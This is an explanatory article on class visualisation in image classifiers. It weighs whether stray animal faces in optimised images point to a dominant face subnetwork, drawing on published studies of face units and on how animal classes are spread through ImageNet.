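# Do animal faces in class visualisations reveal a face subnetwork inside image classifiers?

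## How an image is optimised for a class, and the faces that appear

Class visualisation is a method for inspecting an image classifier, a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a label for what it shows. In ordinary use, the network computes a score for each possible label from a fixed picture. In class visualisation, the researcher instead fixes a label, such as "castle", and an optimisation program gradually changes the pixels of an artificial image until the network's score for that label is high. The finished image gives some indication of which shapes and textures raise the score. The method is one case of feature visualisation, which means optimising an image to activate any chosen part of a network.

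In class visualisations, parts of the object repeat across the frame, colours drift, and things can appear that have no obvious connection with the label. The puzzle is why textures like animal eyes, snouts and faces appear in pictures made for classes that are not animals. One informal explanation is that a pretrained network (one already trained on a large set of photographs) contains a dominant subnetwork for facial features, a connected group of parts that influences the class scores so strongly that optimising for almost anything activates it. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of how a classifier computes a score and how an optimiser raises it.

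### From pixels to logits

Most of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet-1k, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as hen, leopard, hammer, castle and potpie. During training, an algorithm runs the photographs through the network and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, until the correct class usually gets the highest score. The weights stay fixed after training.

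A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer has many filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter slides over the grid and produces one number at every position, large where the patch beneath it matches the filter and near zero elsewhere. The resulting grid of numbers is called a channel. *Feature Visualization I*, a tutorial on Google's InceptionV3 network, describes a middle layer whose channels are each 17 by 17 numbers. "Unit" can mean one number in a channel, also called a neuron, or the whole channel.

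Because each layer takes the previous layer's channels as its input, later units respond to more complicated things. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the Google post that first brought these pictures to a wide public, describes a progression from edges and corners in the first layer, through parts such as a door or a leaf, to entire buildings or trees near the end. Animal parts are common among the things units respond to. An appendix to *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article on the same line of Google networks, shows a layer of GoogLeNet with separate units for dog snouts, primates, snake heads and restaurant dishes.

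The last layer turns all this into class scores. ResNet-18, a small and popular classifier, averages each of its 512 final channels over the picture, which leaves 512 numbers, h₁ to h₅₁₂, none of them negative. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these:

z(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂(x) + b

Here x is the picture, and the weights w and the constant b are specific to one class. The network computes one such sum, called a logit, for each of its 1,000 classes. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer.

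The formula for the hammer logit has no explicit term for faces, but a face could still get into the picture of a hammer in two ways, which look the same in the finished image. An eye-like texture may raise some of the 512 averages that carry positive weight for "hammer", so drawing it increases the logit. Or the texture may contribute nothing to the logit and be left over from the starting noise or from the way the optimiser smooths the image.

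### One run, step by step

Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the underlying problem under the name activation maximisation. In its regularised form, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, set it out, the problem for a class is:

x* = argmax over x of [ z(x) − R(x) ]

In words: among all possible pictures, find the one for which the class logit minus R is largest. R is the regulariser, a penalty on pictures that look unnatural by some simple standard, such as large jumps between neighbouring pixels. The optimiser cannot try all possible pictures, so it starts somewhere and climbs. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the logit would change if that value went up slightly, and then it moves all the pixels a short way in the direction that helps:

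xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂z/∂xₜ − ε₂ ∂R/∂xₜ

The numbers ε₁ and ε₂ set the step size. The calculation is similar to the one used to train a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The optimisation ends when small changes to the image no longer help much, or when the researcher stops it, so it may not find the best possible image.

The regulariser strongly affects how the image looks. Nguyen and colleagues optimised an image without one for the "bell pepper" class of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but people see high-frequency noise.

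*A Brief, Practical Introduction to Feature Visualization in PyTorch*, by Acevedo, gives a complete recipe for ResNet-18, adding one fix at a time with "hen" as the test class. The starting image is 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, so there are 268,203 values to optimise. When Acevedo started from random values over the full colour range, the result looked nothing like a hen. Starting from faint noise around mid-grey produced red, comb-like patches and feathery patterns.

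In each step of his finished recipe, the program copies the image, rotates the copy at random by up to 15 degrees, rescales it by up to 4 per cent, and shifts its colours slightly. It feeds the altered copy through the network and takes the logit of the target class. It then subtracts a penalty of 0.05 times the summed squared distance of all pixel values from mid-grey, which discourages extreme colours. Next it works backwards through the network, the rotation and the rescaling to obtain the gradient for the pixels of the original image, and updates that image. The run takes 200 steps, with a light blur after every tenth.

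The random alterations favour patterns that raise the logit under many small changes of view. A noise pattern that raises it only at one exact position and angle will fail on the next step, when the copy sits slightly differently. Other recipes also shift the image sideways by a few pixels at random, which practitioners call jitter. Some run at several sizes. The later examples in *Feature Visualization I* were optimised, enlarged to 340 pixels, optimised again, enlarged to 380 pixels and optimised a third time. At each size the optimiser can add detail to the result of the previous round. How far these choices change what appears, including the faces, has to be tested by experiment.

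Even a well-regularised run tends to produce fragments of an object. An image optimised for "bell pepper" may contain several pieces of pepper with shiny green skin but no whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned only local cues such as the skin, or that it may be easier for the optimiser to add another local cue than to arrange one coherent object. An eye is a compact, high-contrast local pattern, so we would expect this process to produce stray eyes if eyes raised the logit at all, but this reasoning falls well short of showing that they do.

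### Why the logit, and what else people maximise

A researcher could maximise the probability of a class in place of its logit, and at first sight that seems the more natural target. The trouble lies in the softmax. For a class with logit z, the probability is

p = exp(z) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. The gradient of its logarithm is ∂z/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x. The optimiser can therefore make progress by lowering the logits of the competing classes, without putting anything into the picture that belongs to the target. Olah and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that logits gave them better-looking images. They are less sure why. The standard explanation is the one just given, but they also consider that the softmax might simply be harder to optimise through.

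Maximising a logit does not penalise raising other logits at the same time. Nguyen and colleagues give the example that an image optimised for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the animals look alike. To show what is specific to a class, they recommend maximising the softmax output or its logarithm instead.

The choice between maximising a class's logit and maximising its probability matters for stray faces. Suppose a picture has a hammer logit of 10, a Labrador logit of 5 and far lower logits for all other classes. The probability of "hammer" is then about 99 per cent. If painting a snout into one corner raises the hammer logit to 11 and the Labrador logit to 15, the logit objective improves, but the probability of "hammer" falls to about 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a run that maximises the logit can accept an animal face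 that raises an animal class's logit far more than the target's. Anyone who finds a face in such a picture should therefore check the animal logits as well, and repeat the run with the probability as the target.

The optimiser can also target a single unit inside the network, either one neuron at one position or one channel over the whole image. The resulting image shows what activates that unit, so a unit for dog snouts would be expected to produce dog snouts. Optimising one unit also affects others in the same layer. In *Feature Visualization I*, maximising one channel in a late layer of GoogLeNet raised another channel nearly as much. A class objective instead acts on all the final channels at once, each in proportion to its weight for the class.

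DeepDream maximises the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer, rather than targeting a particular class or unit. Squaring weights each unit's contribution to the gradient by its current activation, so strong responses grow fastest. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the resulting loop with a photograph of clouds, in which a cloud that faintly resembles a bird becomes more bird-like with each pass until a detailed bird appears. Their network was trained mostly on images of animals, and it tended to produce animals.

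This distinction rules out much of the apparent evidence. The famous images of skies full of dog faces are DeepDream images, which are not optimised for a class. They therefore cannot show that a non-animal class activates animal features, though they do show that the network has such features to amplify. Shin's *Feature Visualization*, an interactive page named after the 2017 article, offers channel, whole-layer, logit and probability objectives for the same network, InceptionV1, so it is a convenient way to see how much the choice of objective changes the image.

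### The reports of faces in non-animal classes

The observation is that when an optimiser starts from noise and raises the logit of a non-animal class, a viewer finds a texture in the resulting image that looks like the eyes, snout or face of an animal. Starting from noise matters because a photograph may already contain faces. The choice of class also matters, because photographs of some non-animal classes in ImageNet-1k, such as "dogsled", "oxcart" and "muzzle", routinely include animals. A dog's face in an image optimised for "dogsled" therefore needs no special explanation.

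A documented case would therefore name the network, the class and the recipe, and would report that a face appeared. Several write-ups of class visualisation, including Acevedo's post, give the first three but don't report a face. His post opens with a picture for "castle" and later shows hammer, iPod, slot, potpie and scuba diver beside three animal classes. The text doesn't mention animal faces in any of the object pictures or propose a face subnetwork. Acevedo does notice a general green tint, which he has seen in many of the models he has tried. He theorises that the network acquired a bias towards green because so many training photographs show animals on grass. This is the closest his post comes to the subject, since it suggests that something associated with animals may be affecting pictures of other things.

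The best-known example of extra content in a class visualisation is a human arm. When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for "dumbbell" in one of their own networks, the dumbbells appeared with muscular arms attached. They suggest that the network may never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Class visualisations can therefore include content from outside the object, and here the training photographs are an obvious source. However, an arm is not a face, and a weightlifter is more likely than a dog to appear in a photograph of a dumbbell.

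Tyka's *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016) regularises images with a filter that removes noise while keeping edges sharp. The GoogLeNet classes it shows include chain, pitcher and artichoke. The InceptionV3 tutorial *Image Generation with Classification Models I* regularises images by blurring and repeatedly resizing them. It describes washing machines recognisable by their round glass doors, tractors reduced to tyre tread or a smokestack, and keyboards with well-formed keys but no letters.

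| Source | Network | Non-animal classes | Regularisers | Stray content described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mordvintsev and colleagues | one of Google's own | dumbbell, banana | image statistics like those of natural photographs | human arms with the dumbbells |
| *Class visualization with bilateral filters* | GoogLeNet | chain, pitcher, artichoke | edge-preserving filter | none |
| Acevedo | ResNet-18 | castle, hammer, iPod, slot, potpie, scuba diver | rotation, rescaling, colour penalty, blur | green tint |
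| *Image Generation with Classification Models I* | InceptionV3 | washing machine, tractor, keyboard | blur, resizing, pixel penalty | none for these classes |

These sources document no cases of stray animal faces, but the pictures may still contain some. Someone explaining how to get a recognisable hammer has little reason to mention a possible eye in the corner. The choice of examples also makes such faces harder to find, because pictures selected for their success are a poor sample for studying a defect. Øygard, a programmer who was among the first to publish such pictures, says in *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015) that his mixtures of two classes, such as a gorilla with a French horn, are the best of a larger number he tried.

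The literature mentions eyes in images optimised for hidden units rather than for classes. *Feature Visualization I* points out animal eyes in the image for a channel in a middle layer of InceptionV3, but that channel may well respond to eyes, in which case the eyes are expected. Olah and colleagues provide a closer parallel. They optimised several images together for the same unit and added a term that rewards the images for differing from one another. They warn that this term can make unrelated artefacts appear, and they give eyes as an example. So at least one published remark describes eyes unrelated to the target, but it concerns hidden units, and Olah and colleagues attribute the eyes to the added term.

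Whether a patch counts as a face depends partly on the viewer. In the discussion below *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a post on the single-channel version of the method, one participant wonders how much of the apparent clarity comes from human interpretation. Most people will see a face in two dark spots above a third. Any serious count of faces would need several viewers who do not know which class each picture belongs to, and a rule for what counts as a face.

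Nobody seems to have counted how many object classes produce faces across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Øygard's code repository, *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*, links to an album that could be used for this, with GoogLeNet pictures for every class, and roughly 600 of those classes are not animals. The count would cover only one network and one optimisation method, but it would show whether faces appear in a handful of object classes or in hundreds, which matters because an explanation that fits a handful may be quite wrong for hundreds.

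### Where the hypothesis comes from

The dominant-subnetwork hypothesis is no better documented than the observation. No paper appears to state it in those words, and it is best treated as an informal conjecture. The closest published claim is a remark by Øygard in *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016). He generated images for units in the fifth and last convolutional layer of VGG-S and counted by eye about 50 out of 512 that seemed to detect something related to dogs. He concluded that 10 per cent of the network might be dedicated solely to dogs, which he found surprising. He found only one clear unit for cats.

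Øygard's count does not by itself show that the network has a face subnetwork. The 10 per cent refers to the units of one layer, since he did not count the others. One person sorted the pictures by eye, without a stated criterion. "Dog-related" includes ears and muzzles and does not mean "face", and Øygard thought the network had not learned faces in any detail. In the picture for a unit that detects collars, the face above the collar was a flesh-coloured blob. Most important, he was optimising for units, and he does not claim that the dog units affect pictures for hammers or castles. A tenth of the units in a layer could have almost no effect on the hammer logit if their weights for "hammer" were close to zero. His count does roughly establish that VGG-S has many dog-related units, which gives the conjecture a starting point.

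There are four possible explanations for any face that does appear. The first is the conjecture that the network contains a dominant subnetwork for facial features, meaning one that adds more to the logits of unrelated classes than other subnetworks do, so that raising almost any logit activates it. The second is that the training pictures contain so many animals, some of them in photographs of other things, that animal features became common in the network and tied to object classes. The third is that faces and objects share units, so that an optimiser which raises a unit to draw an object also draws the face to which that unit responds. The fourth is that the recipe produces the faces, because the starting noise, the regulariser and the choice of objective favour eye-like textures that are hardly needed for the class.

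## The case for a dominant face subnetwork

The classes in ImageNet-1k make a dominant face subnetwork plausible. More than a hundred of them are dog breeds, and the head is often the best way to tell two terriers apart, so we would expect a network trained on these photographs to develop many detectors for eyes, snouts and ears. If any of the final channels detect faces, they also feed into the hammer logit, and their weights for "hammer" are unlikely to be exactly zero.

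As an invented example, suppose that a channel for handles has a weight of 0.2 for "hammer" and that the optimiser can raise its average activation to 5, which adds 1 to the logit. A face channel with a weight of only 0.05 adds 1.5 if the optimiser can raise its average activation to 30. A small weight could therefore matter if face channels respond very strongly to the right texture. The optimiser could then easily raise many logits unrelated to faces by adding faces to the image.

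This argument requires that face units exist, that they have positive weights for unrelated classes, and that they are easier to activate than the units that detect the object itself. Most of the published evidence is about whether face units exist.

### Four meanings of "dominant"

A subnetwork could be dominant by count, weight, gradient or reach, and it could be dominant in any one of these ways without the others.

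Dominance by count means that more units in a layer respond to faces than to any other kind of thing. Øygard's estimate that a tenth of one layer in VGG-S is dog-related bears on this kind of dominance. If face units were dominant by count, images optimised for randomly chosen units would often contain faces. Images optimised for classes would not necessarily contain them, because the face units' weights for those classes could be close to zero.

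Dominance by weight concerns the logit itself. Let F be the set of face units among the final channels. What they add to the logit of class c for a picture x is

C(F, c, x) = Σ w_ck h_k(x), summed over the channels k in F

where h_k is the average activation of channel k and w_ck is its weight for the class. F is dominant by weight if this sum is larger than the sum for other groups with the same number of channels. The prediction is that an object's logit would fall sharply if a researcher switched off the face units while the network processed that object's class visualisation.

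The usual training method limits dominance by weight. For each photograph, it changes w_ck in proportion to (y_c − p_c) h_k, where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The p's and the y's each add up to one over the classes, so the changes to a channel's 1,000 weights add up to zero. The weights start at small random values around zero, and a standard penalty on large weights pulls their average closer to zero, so a channel's weights still average roughly zero after training. If a dog-face channel has an average weight of 0.9 over 100 dog classes, its weights must average about −0.1 over the other 900, and a dog's face lowers the logit of any class with a negative weight.

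The conjecture could still hold in two ways. First, some object classes may have positive weights for a face channel while others have more strongly negative ones, although this limits how many classes the faces could appear in. Second, the face textures may work through earlier layers. An eye detector in the middle of the network can feed a final channel that is not a face channel, such as one for round, shiny things. The limit does not apply to the weights between those layers.

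Dominance by gradient is about the optimisation run. The gradient of the logit splits into a part that comes through the face units and a part that comes through everything else:

∂z_c/∂x = Σ (k in F) w_ck ∂h_k/∂x + Σ (k not in F) w_ck ∂h_k/∂x

If face channels contribute more to the gradient than other channel groups of the same size, the optimiser's steps will mostly add face texture. Faces should then appear early in the run. Whether they appear should also depend on the starting noise, because a channel whose output is zero everywhere has no gradient. A face channel that the noise doesn't activate therefore can't influence the first steps, however large its weight.

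Finally, dominance by reach means that the face units add a noticeable amount to the logits of more classes than other subnetworks do. If they do, faces should appear in the visualisations of hundreds of object classes, including classes whose photographs rarely show an animal or a person. The conjecture requires both reach and weight, and even a high count of face units can't establish either.

### A face channel and a dog-head circuit

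In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues gave early evidence that an object classifier can contain face units. They trained a network nearly identical to AlexNet, an influential early classifier, on ImageNet. They also built a program that displays the activation of every channel while the user holds things up to a webcam. In the network's fifth convolutional layer, channel 151's nine strongest responses to the training photographs were all to human faces. The channel also responded to a cat and to lions, and it kept responding when the size, pose or lighting of the face changed.

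ImageNet-1k has no face class, so the network was not directly trained to detect faces. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that it learned to do so because faces provide partial information that is useful for deciding the class later. If so, a face channel affects class logits, as the conjecture requires. However, the paper doesn't identify the classes affected, and a face could be useful partly as evidence against a class.

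The other channels they describe make faces look much less special. They found detectors for text, flowers and fruit in the same part of the network, and text, like faces, has no class in the training set. Channel 2 responds most strongly to dog faces but also responds to flowers. The nine images that activate it most strongly include no flowers, so anyone labelling it from those images would have called it a dog detector and missed its response to flowers.

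The GoogLeNet images in the appendix to *Feature Visualization* show animal parts at several depths. Dog eyes appear in layer 4a, dogs on leads in 4c and cat fur in 4e, alongside bookshelves, wheels and turtle shells. In layer 5b, the deepest shown, most of the images are collages with no clear subject. Any effect the recognisable animal units have on the "hammer" score therefore has to pass through later units that are much harder to label.

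The best evidence for the "subnetwork" part of the conjecture is a description of how one of these networks detects dogs' heads. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the connections between units in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. They use "circuit" for a set of features and the weighted connections between them, which is close to what "subnetwork" means here. They report that the network has many neurons for dog-related features, which they attribute to the many kinds of dog it has to tell apart.

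The dog-head circuit spans four layers. One pathway detects heads that face left, and a mirrored pathway detects heads that face right. At each step the two pathways inhibit each other through negative weights, which sharpens the contrast between them. Units at the end receive positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. This somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. They also report more direct connections from detectors for parts of a head to the later head detectors.

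So at least one widely used classifier has a connected group of units that computes something close to "animal face". But they traced the circuit only as far as the head detectors, not to the logits, so it provides no evidence about how much a dog's head adds to "hammer" or even to "dogsled". The circuit may also not exist in other networks. They describe their evidence that the same features recur across networks as anecdotal, and it covers simple features such as curves.

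If stray faces came from the units at the end of the circuit, we would expect snouts, eyes and ears in a roughly sensible arrangement, perhaps with the left and right views merged. Isolated eyes would point to units earlier in the network, which may serve many purposes besides faces.

### Counting face units in five classifiers

In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested five classifiers already trained on ImageNet-1k: VGG11, VGG13, VGG16, ResNet101 and DenseNet169. They retrained only the final layer of each to sort pictures into faces and objects, using 12,880 photographs of faces and 12,658 of objects. All five networks then sorted more than 97 per cent of new pictures correctly.

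Zhao and colleagues next recorded the units that feed the final layer while the networks processed 300 photographs of faces, 300 of objects and 300 of objects that look like faces. In each network, the activity of 10 to 20 per cent of these units correlated with correct categorisation of faces, and that of 20 to 30 per cent with correct categorisation of objects. Fewer than 10 per cent correlated with both. The retraining left everything before the final layer unchanged, so the face units, which Zhao and colleagues describe as developing during the retraining, must already have responded this way in the original object classifiers. This supports the conjecture, which is about ordinary pretrained networks.

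It is harder to decide whether 10 to 20 per cent makes face units dominant by count. Object units outnumber them in these figures, but the object category includes things as different as teapots and trucks, and a tenth of a layer is a large share for a single kind of thing.

The figure also depends on a lenient criterion. A unit counts as a face unit if its correlation has a p-value below 0.05, with no correction for the number of units tested. Even if no unit's activity were related to faces, about 5 per cent of units would pass, or about 200 of the 4,096 units at this point in a VGG network. Units whose activity is related to faces may pass with only a weak correlation. Over 300 pictures, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough, which accounts for little more than 1 per cent of the variation in a unit's activity.

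A unit can also correlate with faces because it responds to something that often appears with them, such as skin, hair or a plain portrait background. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes a similar case, an early unit that correlates best with cats but appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

### Objects that look like faces

Zhao and colleagues also tested the retrained networks for pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in things like plug sockets. They counted how many of 300 photographs of face-like objects each network labelled as faces, and used 300 photographs of ordinary objects for comparison.

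They then repeated the experiment with networks trained from scratch on Caltech-256, a smaller collection of photographs in 256 categories. Eight assistants searched it for people and animals. They trained one set of networks on a version without people and the other on a version without people or animals.

The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network labelled as faces, with face-like objects before the stroke and ordinary objects after it.

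| Network | Trained on ImageNet-1k | Trained on Caltech-256 without people | Trained on Caltech-256 without people or animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet169 | 20 / 6 | 47 / 38 | 52 / 41 |
| ResNet101 | 15 / 5 | 24 / 11 | 29 / 24 |
| VGG16 | 13 / 5 | 37 / 31 | 38 / 35 |
| VGG13 | 13 / 6 | 37 / 31 | 37 / 31 |
| VGG11 | 15 / 7 | 38 / 32 | 37 / 35 |

All five ImageNet networks labelled face-like objects as faces more often than ordinary objects, so the features they learned from object classes pick up something of a face's layout. But they still labelled at least 80 per cent of the face-like pictures as objects. In VGG11, the average response to face-like objects was also closer to the average response to ordinary objects (a distance of 7.9) than to the average response to real faces (17.8). If a network had a face subnetwork that almost anything could activate, it would presumably have labelled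 more of these pictures as faces. This evidence isn't decisive, because an optimiser can strengthen a faint resemblance to a face over hundreds of steps, whereas a photograph is fixed.

The results without animals are mixed. The Caltech-256 networks trained without animals labelled 24 to 41 per cent of ordinary objects as faces, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for the ImageNet networks. But the Caltech-256 networks trained with animals already had rates of 11 to 38 per cent, so most of the increase came with the change of training set. It is therefore fairer to compare the two groups of Caltech-256 networks. The gap in this rate between face-like and ordinary objects averages 8 percentage points in the networks trained with animals and 5.4 in those trained without them. Without animals, the gap was no longer statistically significant in VGG11 and VGG16, but it grew in DenseNet169.

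Training on animal pictures therefore seems to make a network somewhat more sensitive to face-like patterns, though it isn't necessary for that sensitivity. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because taking out the animals removed 48 categories, and a network trained on fewer and less varied pictures may be worse at many things. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

They also report that removing animals did not change the proportions of face units, object units and units that did both. The statistics behind this claim look wrong. All five networks have the same result, χ² = 6.0 with p = 0.20, and five different networks should not agree so exactly. A chi-squared test produces this result if someone enters two sets of three different percentages as category labels. Each label in one set is then paired with exactly one label in the other, which gives χ² = 3 × 2 = 6 with four degrees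 of freedom, whatever the percentages are. If that happened, the test could not have detected a change of any size.

### Whether the ImageNet networks had seen human faces

For the first experiment, Zhao and colleagues describe the ImageNet networks as having no experience of human faces because the faces in ImageNet-1k are blurred. They cite ImageNet's (2021) update of 11 March. But blurring the images in 2021 does not affect a network trained earlier. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, the work behind the blurred version, found 562,626 human faces in the original photographs, with at least one face in 17 per cent of them. VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* reported that replacing the unblurred version was still only a plan at that time.

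The five sets of weights came from the software library PyTorch, which was distributing pretrained versions of all five networks before 2021. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), another study of face units, used pretrained networks from a 2019 PyTorch release as its examples of networks trained on images containing faces. The five networks had most likely trained on hundreds of thousands of unblurred faces, but this can't be confirmed without training dates for the exact weights.

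This undermines the claim that face units appeared in those networks without exposure to people. It does less damage to the conjecture of a dominant face subnetwork, which depends on the units existing, not on whether people or dogs caused them. The Caltech-256 networks are better evidence on exposure because the assistants removed the people before training began.

In the blurring study, Yang and colleagues also trained several kinds of network on pictures with the human faces blurred or covered, and tested them on pictures treated in the same way. Accuracy was at most 1 percentage point lower than for networks trained and tested on the original pictures. Human faces therefore help little in telling most of the classes apart, so training is less likely to give them great influence over the logits. The faces of dogs and cats stayed visible, so the result does not show how much the networks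 depend on them.

### Face units without faces, and without training

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether a network needs to train on faces to develop face units. They used face-detection software and two human judges to remove every picture with a human or primate face from ImageNet-1k, along with cartoons and other artificial faces. They then dropped the classes that had lost about half their pictures or more. They trained an AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 training photographs, which covered 736 classes, and compared it with PyTorch's AlexNet, which was trained on the unfiltered photographs.

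Their criterion for a face unit was much stricter than Zhao and colleagues'. They averaged each of the 256 channels in the fifth layer over the whole picture, and counted one as a face channel only if faces activated it more than any of 204 object categories did, after correcting for the number of tests. Four channels met this criterion in the ordinary AlexNet and two in the face-deprived one. On average, these channels responded 3.63 times as strongly to faces as to the next category in the ordinary network, and 1.29 times as strongly in the deprived network. Five more deprived networks, trained independently, each had one or two face channels.

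Training on faces evidently sharpens face units but is not necessary for producing them. Xu and colleagues think that general features learned from objects are enough to build a rough representation of a face. Alternatively, the units may have come from animal faces, since the judges were not looking for dogs or cats and those pictures stayed in the training set. The results weaken the case that face channels dominate by number, since they made up only four of 256 channels, or 1.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues' study gives 10 to 20 per cent, and although it used different networks and layers, much of the gap probably comes from the criterion for counting a channel as face-selective.

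The ratio of 3.63 compares one channel's response to faces with the same channel's response to other things, so it doesn't support the idea that face channels respond unusually strongly compared with other channels. Supporting the conjecture would require evidence that an optimiser gains more from a face channel than from a channel for handles.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, tested a network with no training at all. They filled the convolutional layers of AlexNet with random weights and gave the network grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted each position in a channel as a separate unit, which makes 43,264 units in the fifth layer. On average about 250 of these, or 0.6 per cent, responded significantly more to faces than to the other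 pictures. The threshold was p < 0.001 without correction for multiple comparisons, so around 43 units would be expected to pass by chance. The preferred images they generated for such units had a face-like layout.

So the presence of face units in a trained classifier doesn't show that training created them, let alone that it made them dominant. Some units in a large random network will happen to prefer almost any simple and distinctive shape. Baek and colleagues found units selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in their untrained networks, and the classes whose pictures the network grouped most tightly tended to have more selective units. Among the untrained units they examined most closely, 772 were selective for horns and 465 for faces. We wouldn't call those horn units a dominant subnetwork, so the number of face units isn't enough to show that a face subnetwork is dominant.

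When Baek and colleagues then trained their networks on ImageNet in the ordinary way, the total number of face units over ten networks fell by about a sixth, from 4,267 to 3,561, and the remaining units were on average less selective for faces than those in the untrained networks. When they added face pictures to the training photographs, selectivity rose above the untrained level, but the number of units still fell. When they instead used 500 classes without recognisable faces, the total fell to 2,452. This last result agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that removing faces from the training pictures leaves a network with fewer face units. But the drop after ordinary training is evidence against the idea that learning to classify ImageNet makes faces dominant by count.

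The existence of face units implies little about class scores. In an untrained network whose final layer also has random weights, a face unit is as likely to lower the hammer logit as to raise it, and on average it has no more influence than any other unit with similar activity. Dominance by weight or by reach would have to come from how training changes the connections after the face units. None of these studies measured how much face units add to the logits of object classes.

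Untrained networks are only a partial guide to trained ones. *Challenging the Classical View*, a study of how networks recognise identity and expression, found that facial expressions could be classified from the features of a different untrained network with only about 16 per cent accuracy, close to chance. Random weights seem to be enough for a crude preference for faces but not for much detail. The face units that Baek and colleagues found also respond to whole faces. Scrambling a face, which keeps the eyes and mouth but breaks up their arrangement, reduced the response to no more than the level for other objects. Class visualisations often show loose eyes and snouts, and adding these to an image would not increase the activation of units that need a whole face.

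## The case that the faces come from the training pictures

Random weights may be enough to produce a crude preference for faces, but probably not detailed dog eyes and snouts. A trained classifier has to learn such detail from its photographs, which could happen in two ways. One is capacity. A network that must tell hundreds of animals apart develops many detectors for animal parts, and the optimiser then uses whatever detectors exist to produce the image. The other is co-occurrence. People and pets turn up in photographs of objects, so a face becomes real evidence for the object. If capacity is responsible, similar animal textures should appear in the images for all sorts of classes, whereas co-occurrence should produce faces only for classes whose photographs contain them.

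### The animals in ImageNet-1k

Animals account for 398 of the 1,000 classes. In *Bugs in the Data*, for which ecologists checked the wildlife photographs, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) divide them into 269 kinds of wild animal, 127 domestic breeds and two extinct animals, the trilobite and the triceratops. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) grouped the classes by hand into 130 dogs, 88 other mammals, 59 birds, 60 reptiles, fish and amphibians, and 61 invertebrates, which also adds up to 398. Their dog group must include some wild relatives, such as wolves or foxes, because it is larger than the full set of 127 domestic breeds. About a third of the 1,000 classes are animals with a recognisable head and two eyes, not counting the invertebrates.

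The organisers of the ImageNet contest added most of the dogs on purpose. In 2010 they picked classes at random from a much larger collection and removed the obscure ones. For the 2012 contest they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Practitioners who say "ImageNet" usually mean the 2012 version, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

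Cats did not get the same treatment. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree. *BREEDS* (2020), a study of how to regroup the classes, notes that the branch for dogs is 25 times as large as the branch for cats. Øygard's count in VGG-S is also skewed towards dogs, with about 50 dog-related units and one clear cat unit.

Similar classes also take longer to learn, which adds to the capacity argument from the number of photographs. Training changes the weights in proportion to the network's error on each photograph. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 for a photograph of a teapot, the error is 0.02. If it gives the correct breed 0.4 for a photograph of a terrier and spreads the rest over other terriers, the error is 0.6, thirty times as large. Lookalike classes can therefore keep changing the weights long after the network has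 learned the easy ones. A detector that responds equally to all dogs does not reduce this error, so we expect training to produce more specific detectors, such as ones for the set of the ears or the length of the muzzle.

Some of these errors remain at the end of training. In the face-blurring study, Yang and colleagues also report results for 15 types of network trained on the original photographs. On average, these networks ranked the correct label first for only 50.8 per cent of Eskimo dogs and 46.3 per cent of Siberian huskies, although they ranked it in the top five for at least 95 per cent of both.

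Still, dogs may not take up more than their share of the network. Øygard's 50 units were about 10 per cent of their layer, while dogs make up 12 or 13 per cent of the classes. His count is too rough to be conclusive.

### Why DeepDream produces dogs

Mordvintsev and colleagues attributed the animals in their DeepDream images to the network having been trained mostly on animals. "Mostly" is too strong if they used ImageNet-1k, where animals are 40 per cent of the classes. Hertzmann, in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, gives a more specific explanation, which he credits to one of ImageNet's creators. Dogs are 12 per cent of the ImageNet contest's photographs because the organisers wanted one group of closely related classes and happened to choose dogs. Earlier collections of closely related classes had used birds or styles of clothing.

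But 12 per cent is still a minority, and household objects seldom appear in DeepDream images even though they have many classes of their own. Hertzmann suggests that this is because the objects look so different from one another. All birds have eyes and beaks, whereas a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common.

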